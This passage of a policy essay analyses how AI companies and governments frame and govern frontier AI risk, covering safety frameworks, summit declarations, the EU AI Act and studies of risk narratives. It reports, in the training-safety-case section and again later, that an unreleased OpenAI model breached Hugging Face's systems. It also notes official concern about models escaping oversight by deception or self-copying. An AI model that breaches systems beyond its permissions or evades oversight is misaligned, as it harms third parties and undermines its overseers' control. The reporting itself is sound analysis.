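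Companies can also remove a category of risk. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its definition of a severe harm for this framework. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's own earlier threshold described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. He agreed that society would also have to respond to persuasive AI, but didn't think this excused the company. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework later that year. The two companies had chosen different harms to plan for, and no experiment had shown either to be wrong.

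The company then decides how much ability is too much. Anthropic's threshold for ordinary weapons is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels, "High" for capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for capability that could open unprecedented new ones.

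Thresholds change often. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the company redefined its threshold for automated research in April 2026 because readers had found the wording ambiguous, and revised the one for new weapons in May. By July, Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fourth revision in less than five months. These revisions may well be improvements, since knowledge changes quickly. But the public has no vote on them, and a threshold constrains a company only weakly if the company can change it.

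Evaluation is the most technical step, though it still involves judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked. That August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in a model called Astra. It counted this uncertainty against the model and told the public without waiting for proof of danger.

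If a model has reached a threshold, the company needs safeguards. For ordinary weapons, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous requests, checks on trusted users, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. These safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether they do. Engineers can measure how often a filter fails, but someone must still decide how many failures people should accept for the risk to be "sufficiently" minimized.

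The last decision is whether the benefit of going ahead justifies the remaining risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that judgment, and the company promises to publish its reasons. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations and management has the final say. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework gives the decision to an internal governance body. All three companies use technical evidence to inform a decision they make themselves.

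Governments have begun to take over parts of this procedure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and reports that these provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. A legislature can amend a law against a company's wishes, which gives outsiders a power they lacked when the frameworks were voluntary. But legislators who start from the companies' categories may also repeat their omissions, which compliance checks will not reveal.

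### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. This commitment, which Anthropic held until February 2026, was a conditional limit, meaning a restriction that applies once a test or event triggers it and lifts when safeguards are in place. It did not depend on what other companies did.

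In Version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. It promised that its protections against new biological weapons would be at least as strong as its existing ones. It recommended that the industry go further, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal a model or get around its safeguards, but it would not commit to following such recommendations alone. It argued that the total risk depends on several developers. If one paused development to improve its safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

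That argument holds only if a lone pause would do more harm than good. A company that stops removes whatever danger its next model would have added, but also loses research and some influence over its rivals. In the earlier example of two developers, a lone pause reduced the risk from 2% to 1.8%. Anthropic thinks a pause could increase the risk instead, but its policy doesn't estimate either effect. The company also conceded that the situation had not yet arisen. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most of them probably do, but if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

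Anthropic retained two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

1. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
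2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

If only two companies are at the frontier and both have made the second promise, then once one can show that it has strong safeguards, the other must match them or wait. If neither has strong safeguards, the promise requires nothing of either. If a third company arrives with weak safeguards, the one that was behind no longer has to catch up, because the promise applies only when all its competitors have strong safeguards. The promise can therefore help maintain good practice across an industry, but it does little to start it.

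Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Any company has that freedom, and stating it is not a promise to pause. The same month, Anthropic gave the trust more power over outside review of its risk reports, including the right to approve the reviewers. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the published report that outsiders can't assess its conclusions. The company says it will work towards review in other cases.

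GovAI thinks it is better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. It adds that the effect will depend on what Anthropic and its rivals do next. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both seem to be right. An honest policy is more useful to a government than a false one, since it shows what voluntary action can't deliver. But people who took a job at Anthropic or argued against regulation because of the old pledge can fairly complain, and they have less reason to trust the next pledge.

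Anthropic's new policy is more political in its framing than the old one. The company now attributes part of the danger to competition, which is a radical answer to the question about cause. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must show their systems are safe and whether they have succeeded, and that countries coordinate their rules. That would be a considerable change, but existing institutions could carry it out, so the framing is mixed.

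### When developers ask for political decisions

Companies have sometimes admitted that they shouldn't make certain decisions. In one of the documents that De and colleagues studied, Google wrote that some uses of AI could transform society so much that leaving the standards to companies would be "undemocratic". It also said that self-regulation and co-regulation, in which companies and governments share the task, work best in the vast majority of cases. De and colleagues suspect that treating a few cases as exceptional strengthens Google's authority over the rest. The concession also means much less if Google decides which cases are exceptional.

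Amodei went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier", a September 2026 essay. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The essay treats the speed of development as a choice, while most safety frameworks take it for granted. On that question it is closer to the radical position than a typical framework is, though "pacing" assumes that development continues.

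Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, the only one it can take alone. In Version 3.0, the company likewise promised what it could do by itself and recommended the rest. The second step raises a question about authority, because a handful of chief executives who agreed on how fast AI should advance would be making an important public decision in private, even if they chose a slower pace. Competition authorities might also object, because rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Governments could deal with both problems by setting the pace themselves or supervising the agreement, so the second step may depend on politics as much as the third.

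Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. This position treated compliance as a matter for government as well as the company. How much OpenAI would still decide for itself depends on what the rules require. A law that made each developer publish a framework and follow it would make the developer's commitments binding, but the developer would still choose the thresholds. If a public body set them, the company would no longer make the central decision. National rules could add to state laws such as California's or replace them with weaker ones.

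A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers have usually discussed safety cases in connection with release, but OpenAI's statement concerns safety cases for training. A model can do damage before it is released. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. A safety case for training would require developers to consider such dangers before the model is finished.

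If OpenAI's managers both wrote and accepted the case for a training run, the arrangement would remain an internal procedure. They might be conscientious and still underestimate a risk to other people, because the company would get most of the benefit from going ahead. If a regulator could reject the case and stop the training, the arrangement would work more like a licence, even if the evidence and engineering were identical.

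### Sincere concern or self-interest

Companies have an interest in describing the risk as technical. If it is, the people who understand the technology seem the right ones to deal with it, and companies can keep selling it in the meantime. Detailed safety rules may also cost a large company less, relative to its income, than a small rival. Requests for "surgical" regulation and for caution about liability are consistent with this self-interest, as is Anthropic's decision to drop a pledge that might have forced it to stop while others continued.

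But the same record includes statements that a purely selfish company would probably have left out. Anthropic admits in Version 3.0 that its safety goals can conflict with immediate commercial priorities, and it promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. It also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, which counts against the suspicion that it wants to burden them with it. OpenAI said publicly that it could not rule out a critical hacking ability in its own model. These admissions may also serve the companies, because candour wins trust and warnings advertise how powerful a product is. But a reader who dismisses every admission as marketing could not accept any document as evidence of sincerity.

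The two motives are especially hard to separate because they often lead to the same actions. OpenAI's charter states that the company must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence what the technology does to society. Anthropic's case against pausing unilaterally depends on a similar belief. Someone who sincerely holds it will want the company to build powerful models, attract investors and stay ahead, and so will someone who only wants to be rich. The belief is also convenient, and people seldom scrutinize arguments that let them keep doing what they enjoy. A developer can therefore describe its motives honestly without having examined them as well as it thinks.

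Documents can show what a company promised, whether it changed the promise and who makes the final decision, but evidence of motive has to come from elsewhere. Pérez-Urbina recommends comparing what executives say with how their companies design products, lobby and invest. Training pauses like those of 2026 are useful evidence if they cost a company revenue or let a rival catch up, and less useful if the company had to stop anyway to repair its systems. Lobbying for a rule that hurt a developer more than its competitors, or accepting liability that its lawyers could have avoided, would be stronger evidence.

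A company's motives matter most when the public has to rely on its promises. A company that cares about safety may keep an unenforceable promise against its own interests, which a cynical company will not do. If a regulator can inspect a model and refuse its release, people have less need to know what the chief executive really thinks. Sincerity also doesn't settle who should decide which risks to accept, because an honest company can still accept a risk on behalf of people who would have refused it.

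## How governments describe the problem

Outsiders can rarely enforce a developer's promise until a government makes it law, and what a government demands depends on what it thinks the problem is. In 2023 governments warned of catastrophe from AI, but by 2025 many were talking mainly about prosperity. In September 2026 the American president signed an accord on "super intelligence" with some of the companies that hope to build it.

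### Strategies before the summits

In the first AI strategies, governments set out what they wanted from the technology. Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges*, examined 49 documents that governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks in Europe and the United States issued from 2016 to 2018, and found two frames. In one, AI brings economic growth and helps a country compete. An all-party group of British parliamentarians, for instance, repeated an estimate that AI would add £140 billion to the economy by 2034, and the European Commission warned that industry "cannot miss the train". In the other frame, AI helps to solve societal challenges such as disease and climate change.

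In the growth frame, the usual remedies were research money and skilled workers. If we work backwards from these remedies, using Bacchi's method, the problem was that a country might fall behind. The documents tended to present regulation as a threat to competitiveness, although the Commission thought sound rules would give Europe an advantage. In the societal frame, AI was the remedy. Ulnicane objects that problems like climate change also need political and economic changes, and that nobody can guarantee success. The documents often mention both frames together but say almost nothing about what should happen if they conflict.

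Ulnicane studied the purposes people gave for AI, so her results can't show how much the same documents said about danger. They do show a precedent for the enthusiasm of 2025, since governments had described AI as a race for growth well before they described it as a possible catastrophe.

### Four summits

| Text | Problem | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies of 2016–2018 | Falling behind rivals, and unsolved social problems | Too little investment and skill | Research money, training and wider use of AI |
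| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control, perhaps catastrophic | Capabilities that nobody fully understands | Research, testing and cooperation |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Severe risks, and benefits that people miss or share unequally | What models can do without safeguards, and people who misuse them | Thresholds, outside evaluation, safety institutes and support for innovation |
| Paris, February 2025 | Unequal access to AI and its benefits | Rapid change and, by implication, too narrow an industry | A more diverse industry and help for developing countries |

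In the Bletchley Declaration, governments mostly promised to learn about the risks of frontier AI. In the text that the UK government published, they resolve to identify and understand these risks and "as appropriate act". They also accept that their policies may differ with national circumstances, so a government could keep its promises without passing any law.

Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union were more specific at Seoul, where they named two kinds of severe risk, according to the summit texts reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A model might help people outside government make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted to identify thresholds at which such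 risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Their suggested criteria include the broader system around a model, which partly answers Dobbe's complaint that safety experts look only at the model. They did not list the use of AI weapons by states among the severe risks.

The Seoul ministers' statement on thresholds for severe risk was the closest the summits came to a conditional limit. But such a threshold only defines when a risk is severe, not what to do about it, and the ministers mentioned only "appropriate mitigations". Several large developers promised at the same summit to write safety frameworks, so in practice the companies set the thresholds. Governments agreed on none of their own in Paris. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign the leaders'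 declaration at Seoul.

In the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the participants call the rapid development of AI a "major paradigm shift". Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the statement, and that the summit called for action on inequality, help for developing countries and a more diverse AI "ecosystem". The call for diversity implies that too few people or companies shape AI now. The Paris text was more political than the Bletchley paragraph on frontier risk in that it addressed who builds AI and who benefits from it, though it gave catastrophe less attention.

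The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance attacked "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. A government's refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence of how it frames AI risk unless it also gives its reasons.

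A few months later the G7, a group of rich democracies, issued a statement on AI and prosperity that did not contain the word "safety". Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, treats the omission as part of a wider shift. The omission is weak evidence by itself, but Kraus also compares the statement with the G7's 2023 code of conduct. The code recommended tests for biological threats, whereas the 2025 statement focused mainly on the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on AI.

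Kraus thinks Donald Trump's return to office explains much, but not all, of this turn. In 2022 France proposed extending Europe's planned AI law to general-purpose models. Eighteen months later, well before Trump was re-elected, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that developers of such models should regulate themselves. In between, ChatGPT had appeared and the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of Mistral's co-founders, a former French minister, warned that the law could kill the company.

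India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. The organisers made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes. In just over two years, the key word in the summits' titles had changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact". However, a summit's programme is weaker evidence of what governments think has gone wrong than a text they have signed.

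### Britain waits to legislate

The British government did more than any other to put the dangers of frontier AI on the international agenda, but Britain still has no law aimed at the companies that build it. Ritchie and colleagues trace how this happened. In March 2023 ministers thought specific rules for foundation models were "premature". That autumn Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that developers should not mark their own homework, but asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. His government put £100 million into what became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2024 it predicted that every country would eventually want binding requirements on the most capable systems.

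Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man". Labour then won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The new government did not introduce a bill, and ministers' September 2026 update on AI listed none. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government feared losing investment, particularly from the United States. Kyle, by then the minister in charge, said that some of these companies spent more on innovation than the British state, and that he had to deal with them using the statecraft normally reserved for other countries.

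That remark identifies a cause the Bletchley signatories left out. If a minister has to negotiate with a company as if it were a foreign power, better tests alone will not give him the authority to refuse it anything. The official diagnosis was a lack of knowledge, which justified both building an institute and waiting. Ministers are still waiting, although the institute has since learned a good deal about what models can do.

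In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Kraus, the institute said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. Its main work would still cover a model that helps someone build a weapon, but no longer a hiring tool that rejects women. The word "security" also suggests a hostile person, which fits misuse better than loss of control over an AI system.

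The change is defensible because other British regulators already enforce the law on discrimination and data protection, and an institute with few experts may do better work on fewer subjects. Experts there still test models, so the renaming changed which harms the institute covers but not its technical approach to them.

### The United States from red tape to the accord

President Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to tell the government about the training and safety tests of systems more advanced than any that then existed. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A few months later his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology as well. This went further than the British renaming because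 it made foreign regulation one of the problems the body had to solve.

The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on removing red tape. It describes AI as too important to "smother in bureaucracy" so early, and presents China as the rival to beat. The plan also calls for research into how models work and how to control them, and for tests for national security risks, but these measures support the main goal of winning the AI race. The main problem it describes is that America might build too slowly, much as Europe's main worry in 2018 was falling behind.

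The plan also recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a widely used federal guide to AI risk. Kraus explains that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. The term's broad meaning had helped different groups cooperate, but now politicians who objected to work on bias could become suspicious of work on biological weapons because both were called "AI safety".

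By September 2026 the Trump administration was again describing AI as a danger, or at least as something that needed watching. On the 29th, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press reported as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the arrangement. The accord cannot be enforced in court, though Trump called it morally binding.

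Those remedies imply that the problem is weak supervision inside companies. An auditor can address part of that by checking whether staff followed the company's rules. But if the company also chose how much risk the rules allow, the audit leaves the most political decision with the company. Despite the accord's dramatic title, its framing is moderate, because the signatories accept that companies will keep building more powerful systems.

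Voluntary promises can still shape later codes and laws. A former Biden adviser described how the G7 based its code of conduct largely on commitments that companies had made to the White House, and companies' safety frameworks later influenced laws. The accord could likewise become a draft for legislation, but it could also give Congress a reason not to legislate.

### Binding duties in the European Union

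The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets legal requirements rather than relying on voluntary promises. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to businesses that build on them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

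That threshold measures the size of the training effort, not the danger. It has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model. But Ritchie and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for the most capable models was growing fourfold a year. At that rate a developer whose best model used a tenth of the threshold would cross it after

log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.66 years,

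or about 20 months. A fixed number therefore covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, unless the European Commission uses its power to change it.

In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) argue that even this law accepts the industry's view of the problem. Technosolutionism is the habit of treating social problems as technical ones. They compared the Act with the 2025 code of practice that helps developers comply with it, and with ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. For each text they asked, among other things, what future its authors wanted, whom they made responsible and whether they saw AI as a problem or a solution.

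Oleart and Flores Moleón found that all three groups of authors expected Europe to manage the risks and enjoy the benefits. The 2019 experts had at least warned that no code could replace ethical reasoning, whereas the 2025 code consists largely of tests, reports and procedures. Oleart and Flores Moleón object in particular to the phrase "human-centric AI", because it is unclear which humans it refers to. The owner of an AI company and a badly paid worker who labels its data have different interests, and a phrase that covers both can depoliticise the matter by hiding the conflict.

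Their best evidence is the code. Companies that sign it set their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office, and release a model if it meets them. A public body can challenge the result, but the company first decides how much danger other people should bear.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They stress that the Act mentions "providers" but not Big Tech. Laws normally regulate categories so that they also bind companies that don't exist yet, and OpenAI is a provider whether or not the Act names it. They also write that the Act does not acknowledge AI's material impact, but it requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption, though it doesn't limit it. The Act also bans some uses of AI, which is a political choice about what people may do with the technology. Oleart and Flores Moleón call "human-centrism"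 a discourse meant to deceive the public, but a reading of three texts is not enough to support that claim about motive.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package that would loosen several digital laws. Many critics saw it as a betrayal of European principles. Oleart and Flores Moleón saw it as an acceleration of the Commission's existing approach, since the Commission had always wanted Europe to adopt AI. The National Law Review reported that the part on AI took effect in July 2026. That part postpones the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, which fits Oleart and Flores Moleón's account less well than the delay does.

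### China, and whether "safety" means the same thing everywhere

Chinese officials use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which are binding, commit the state to giving development and security equal weight. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and those whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. On this account, much of the danger comes from what a model tells people and what they might do as a result, so officials hold the provider responsible for the content.

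The Chinese government has no doubt that a state may decide what AI is for, which many Western governments hesitate to say. Its framing is still moderate, because it wants development to continue under existing institutions. China's case also shows why official texts are weak evidence that a problem is technical, since a problem can look technical in them either because people agree on the goals or because those who disagree can't safely say so.

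Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used software to compare what "safety" means in Chinese, European and American policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The program moved a window of 15 words through each collection and recorded which words appeared together. For two words *a* and *b*, the score is

NPMI(a, b) = ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / (−ln p(a, b)),

where p(a) is the share of windows that contain *a*, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. The score is 0 if the words meet only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if neither appears without the other. The closest companion of "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.52), "robustness" in the American ones (0.38) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.24).

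Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. Europe certifies a product, America improves a system's performance, and China keeps part of its social infrastructure stable. Guo and Zhang think coordination fails because the governments are not regulating the same thing, even when they sincerely want to cooperate.

The word counts support the European finding much better than the American one. "Health" appears in 975 European windows, and 715 of these also contain "safety". "Robustness" appears in only 15 American windows. A 15-word window passes over each word 15 times, so this is probably a single mention. The same is true of "reliability", the next word on the list. The finding that American officials treat safety as engineering performance may therefore rest on one or two sentences. "Harm" has a lower score (0.18), but it shares 147 windows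 with "safety" and is better evidence of what those officials meant. The American collection includes Biden's executive order, so it is weak evidence of policy under Trump.

Governments that mean different things by "safety" can still cooperate on a particular danger. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although their governments had very different ideas of safety. Two governments could likewise agree on how to test whether an AI system helps people make biological weapons, without agreeing on what AI is. Guo and Zhang give a good reason to distrust a declaration that only promises "safe AI", but a less convincing reason to expect every agreement to fail.

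### African governments and structural safety

Most African countries use frontier models built by companies elsewhere. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued from 2023 to 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union, as well as the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They separated "proximate" safety, which covers present harms such as disinformation and biased software, from "structural" safety, which covers concentrated power, weaker democracy, dependence on foreign technology and advanced systems that pursue the wrong goals. Structural safety is therefore broader than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk.

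All fourteen strategies gave development a high priority. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as high in two (Nigeria's and Morocco's), medium or medium-high in six, and low in six. When governments discussed danger, they nearly always meant proximate harms. The researchers found little sustained engagement with structural safety in any of the strategies, even though having a strategy puts these countries ahead of their neighbours.

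Governments' speeches and strategies sometimes differed on safety. Ethiopia's strategy received a medium-high rating for safety, but its leaders' public statements received a low one. The prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said that his country's slumber worried him more than AI did. As with companies and parliaments, the purpose of each speech or strategy may explain part of the difference.

Poverty is the usual explanation for why African governments pay little attention to AI safety. A government that can't provide reliable electricity may consider it a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but point out that disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already happening. Familiar harms are easier to legislate against than "concentration of power" because they have identifiable victims and fit existing laws. Large technology companies also influence which problems governments notice.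 African countries have little say in rules made elsewhere, and only one belongs to the international network of safety institutes.

The two researchers probably overstate the absence. They report that Kenya's strategy treats "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as challenges. Both are about dependence and concentrated power, which the researchers' own definition of structural safety includes. They also left out some material because of language and translation problems, and chose only statements mainly about AI, so a minister's remarks on foreign dependence in a speech on trade would not have counted.

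The Bletchley signatories, who included the governments with the most influence over frontier developers, gave little attention to concentrated power, so it would be unfair to fault only African governments for their silence on it. An African government cannot slow development in California, and may reasonably put its effort into schools and hospitals. But it can decide how much to depend on one foreign supplier, and that decision becomes harder to reverse once hospitals and tax offices run on the supplier's system.

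### Historic danger and light measures

Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues argue that official measures did not match the official language of 2023. Politicians described a turning point in history, after which AI might bring enormous benefits or irreparable harm, but then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and safety institutes with limited powers. The researchers ask who, if the moment really was historic, controls when, where and how companies develop frontier AI. Talks about testing models before release do not change who has that control.

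The gap between the warnings and the measures was real, but a grave warning doesn't always call for strong measures. The Bletchley signatories wrote of a "potential" for catastrophic harm. Under the stopping rule described earlier, a very large loss with a very small probability may justify only research, and in 2023 nobody could estimate the probability well. Leslie and colleagues also need to show that the danger was likely enough, or delay harmful enough, to justify more than governments did.

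Governments may have exaggerated for effect, meant what they said but failed to agree on anything stronger, or regarded the institutes as a first step. If the institutes were a first step, stronger measures should have followed as evidence accumulated. The European Union did bind developers by law, though it has since delayed other parts of the Act. Britain promised a law but did not introduce one. The United States replaced a duty to report with deregulation and then with a voluntary accord. The first-step explanation therefore fits the European Union fairly well but Britain and the United States badly. This record is not enough to determine whether those two governments lacked the conviction or the ability to adopt stronger measures.

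Stricter measures would not necessarily satisfy Leslie and colleagues, because their question is about who sets the agenda. A government could introduce strict licences, write the conditions with the three largest developers and still leave those companies in charge of where the technology goes.

### The case for going slowly

Ministers who hesitate to regulate can cite uncertainty, but this is a better argument against detailed safety standards than against rules that would reduce the uncertainty. A detailed law written around the chatbots of 2023 would have aged badly, as the EU's computing threshold may do. Biden's order required companies to report their tests without telling them how to build a model. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, acknowledged in 2024 that hasty rules could become outdated, but warned that waiting leaves present harms unaddressed, lets other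 countries set the terms and leaves businesses uncertain.

Governments also lack expertise. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, found that British regulators had too little knowledge of AI and too few resources, and coordinated poorly. A regulator that cannot understand a company's evidence may approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one. Britain has shown that a state can improve on this by hiring experts, and a state that has done so can't use ignorance as an excuse indefinitely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but found that Britain's worked as fast as a start-up. He is not a fully independent judge, since that body tests Anthropic's models.

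Competition between states is the hardest of these difficulties. If Britain alone imposed expensive duties on developers, they could train their models elsewhere, and British people would still face most of the danger. The two developers in the earlier example had the same problem. This argument is much stronger for Britain or Kenya than for the European Union, whose market few companies want to lose, or for the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

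American officials say that their rival is China, which American law cannot bind. They are right that a pause by one side could give the other the lead. But that risk is also a reason to seek limits that both sides could check, and the agreement on nuclear weapons suggests that China and the United States can sometimes accept narrow limits.

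## What framing does to opinion and policy

A president who calls AI a race with China presumably wants voters and legislators to see it that way, but his speech can't show whether they do. A framing might change what the public worries about, how lawmakers behave, or which options people propose. Each effect needs its own evidence, because the public can become more afraid of a danger without lawmakers spending more time on it.

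### The distraction claim

The best-known claim about framing in this field is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by warning of a danger nobody can observe yet, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and the companies look like the only people who can control their products.

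His evidence is mostly about timing. A 2016 American government document and a 2021 European one listed the risks of AI without mentioning societal collapse. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new models, but none of them observed it. By September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the *Statement on AI Risk*, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States.

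This order of events also fits a simpler explanation. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so officials may have become more worried because the models had improved. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives secretly agreed on a plan. He thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, explain how talk of AI ending civilisation could turn social conflicts into technical ones. They start from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's idea of a moral panic, in which public outrage at a supposed threat far exceeds the harm it does. Newspapers and officials usually direct the outrage at a marginal group, but with AI, the people selling the product raise the alarm themselves, which makes the product sound valuable. Because "AI" covers everything from chatbots to small programs that read medical scans,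 people easily imagine it as a single creature with a will of its own and then ask how to control it. That is a question for engineers, and it draws attention away from who gets the electricity, who owns the data and who makes the money.

The two authors apply this to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. In their view, people treated a security failure at OpenAI as the unpredictable behaviour of a "rogue" agent, when they could have judged it under ordinary cybersecurity and product safety law. The case is a good example of a technical description hiding a question of responsibility, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction was the cause, since any company has a reason to blame its software.

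Luccioni and LaCroix offer a theory without data of their own, and some of the events they describe count against it. They call opposition to data centres one of the most bipartisan issues in the American midterm elections of November 2026, and report temporary halts to construction in San Francisco, New York state and Thailand. The people behind these halts are arguing about water, land and electricity, which are the conflicts that talk of extinction is supposed to hide. More than three years of warnings about extinction have not kept these conflicts out of elections, though people might have objected sooner without the warnings.

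### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned participants to read five headlines, with opening lines, about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style stayed constant. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

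The table shows how ratings changed among people who read about existential risk, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
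| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May), borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 would look significant at the usual 5% level. Distraction would appear as a negative number in the last three rows. The only negative number there is the drop of 0.42 points in May, and it did not recur in June, when more people took part and each rated every type of outcome. Calculations from the published figures show that the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as May's looks unlikely.

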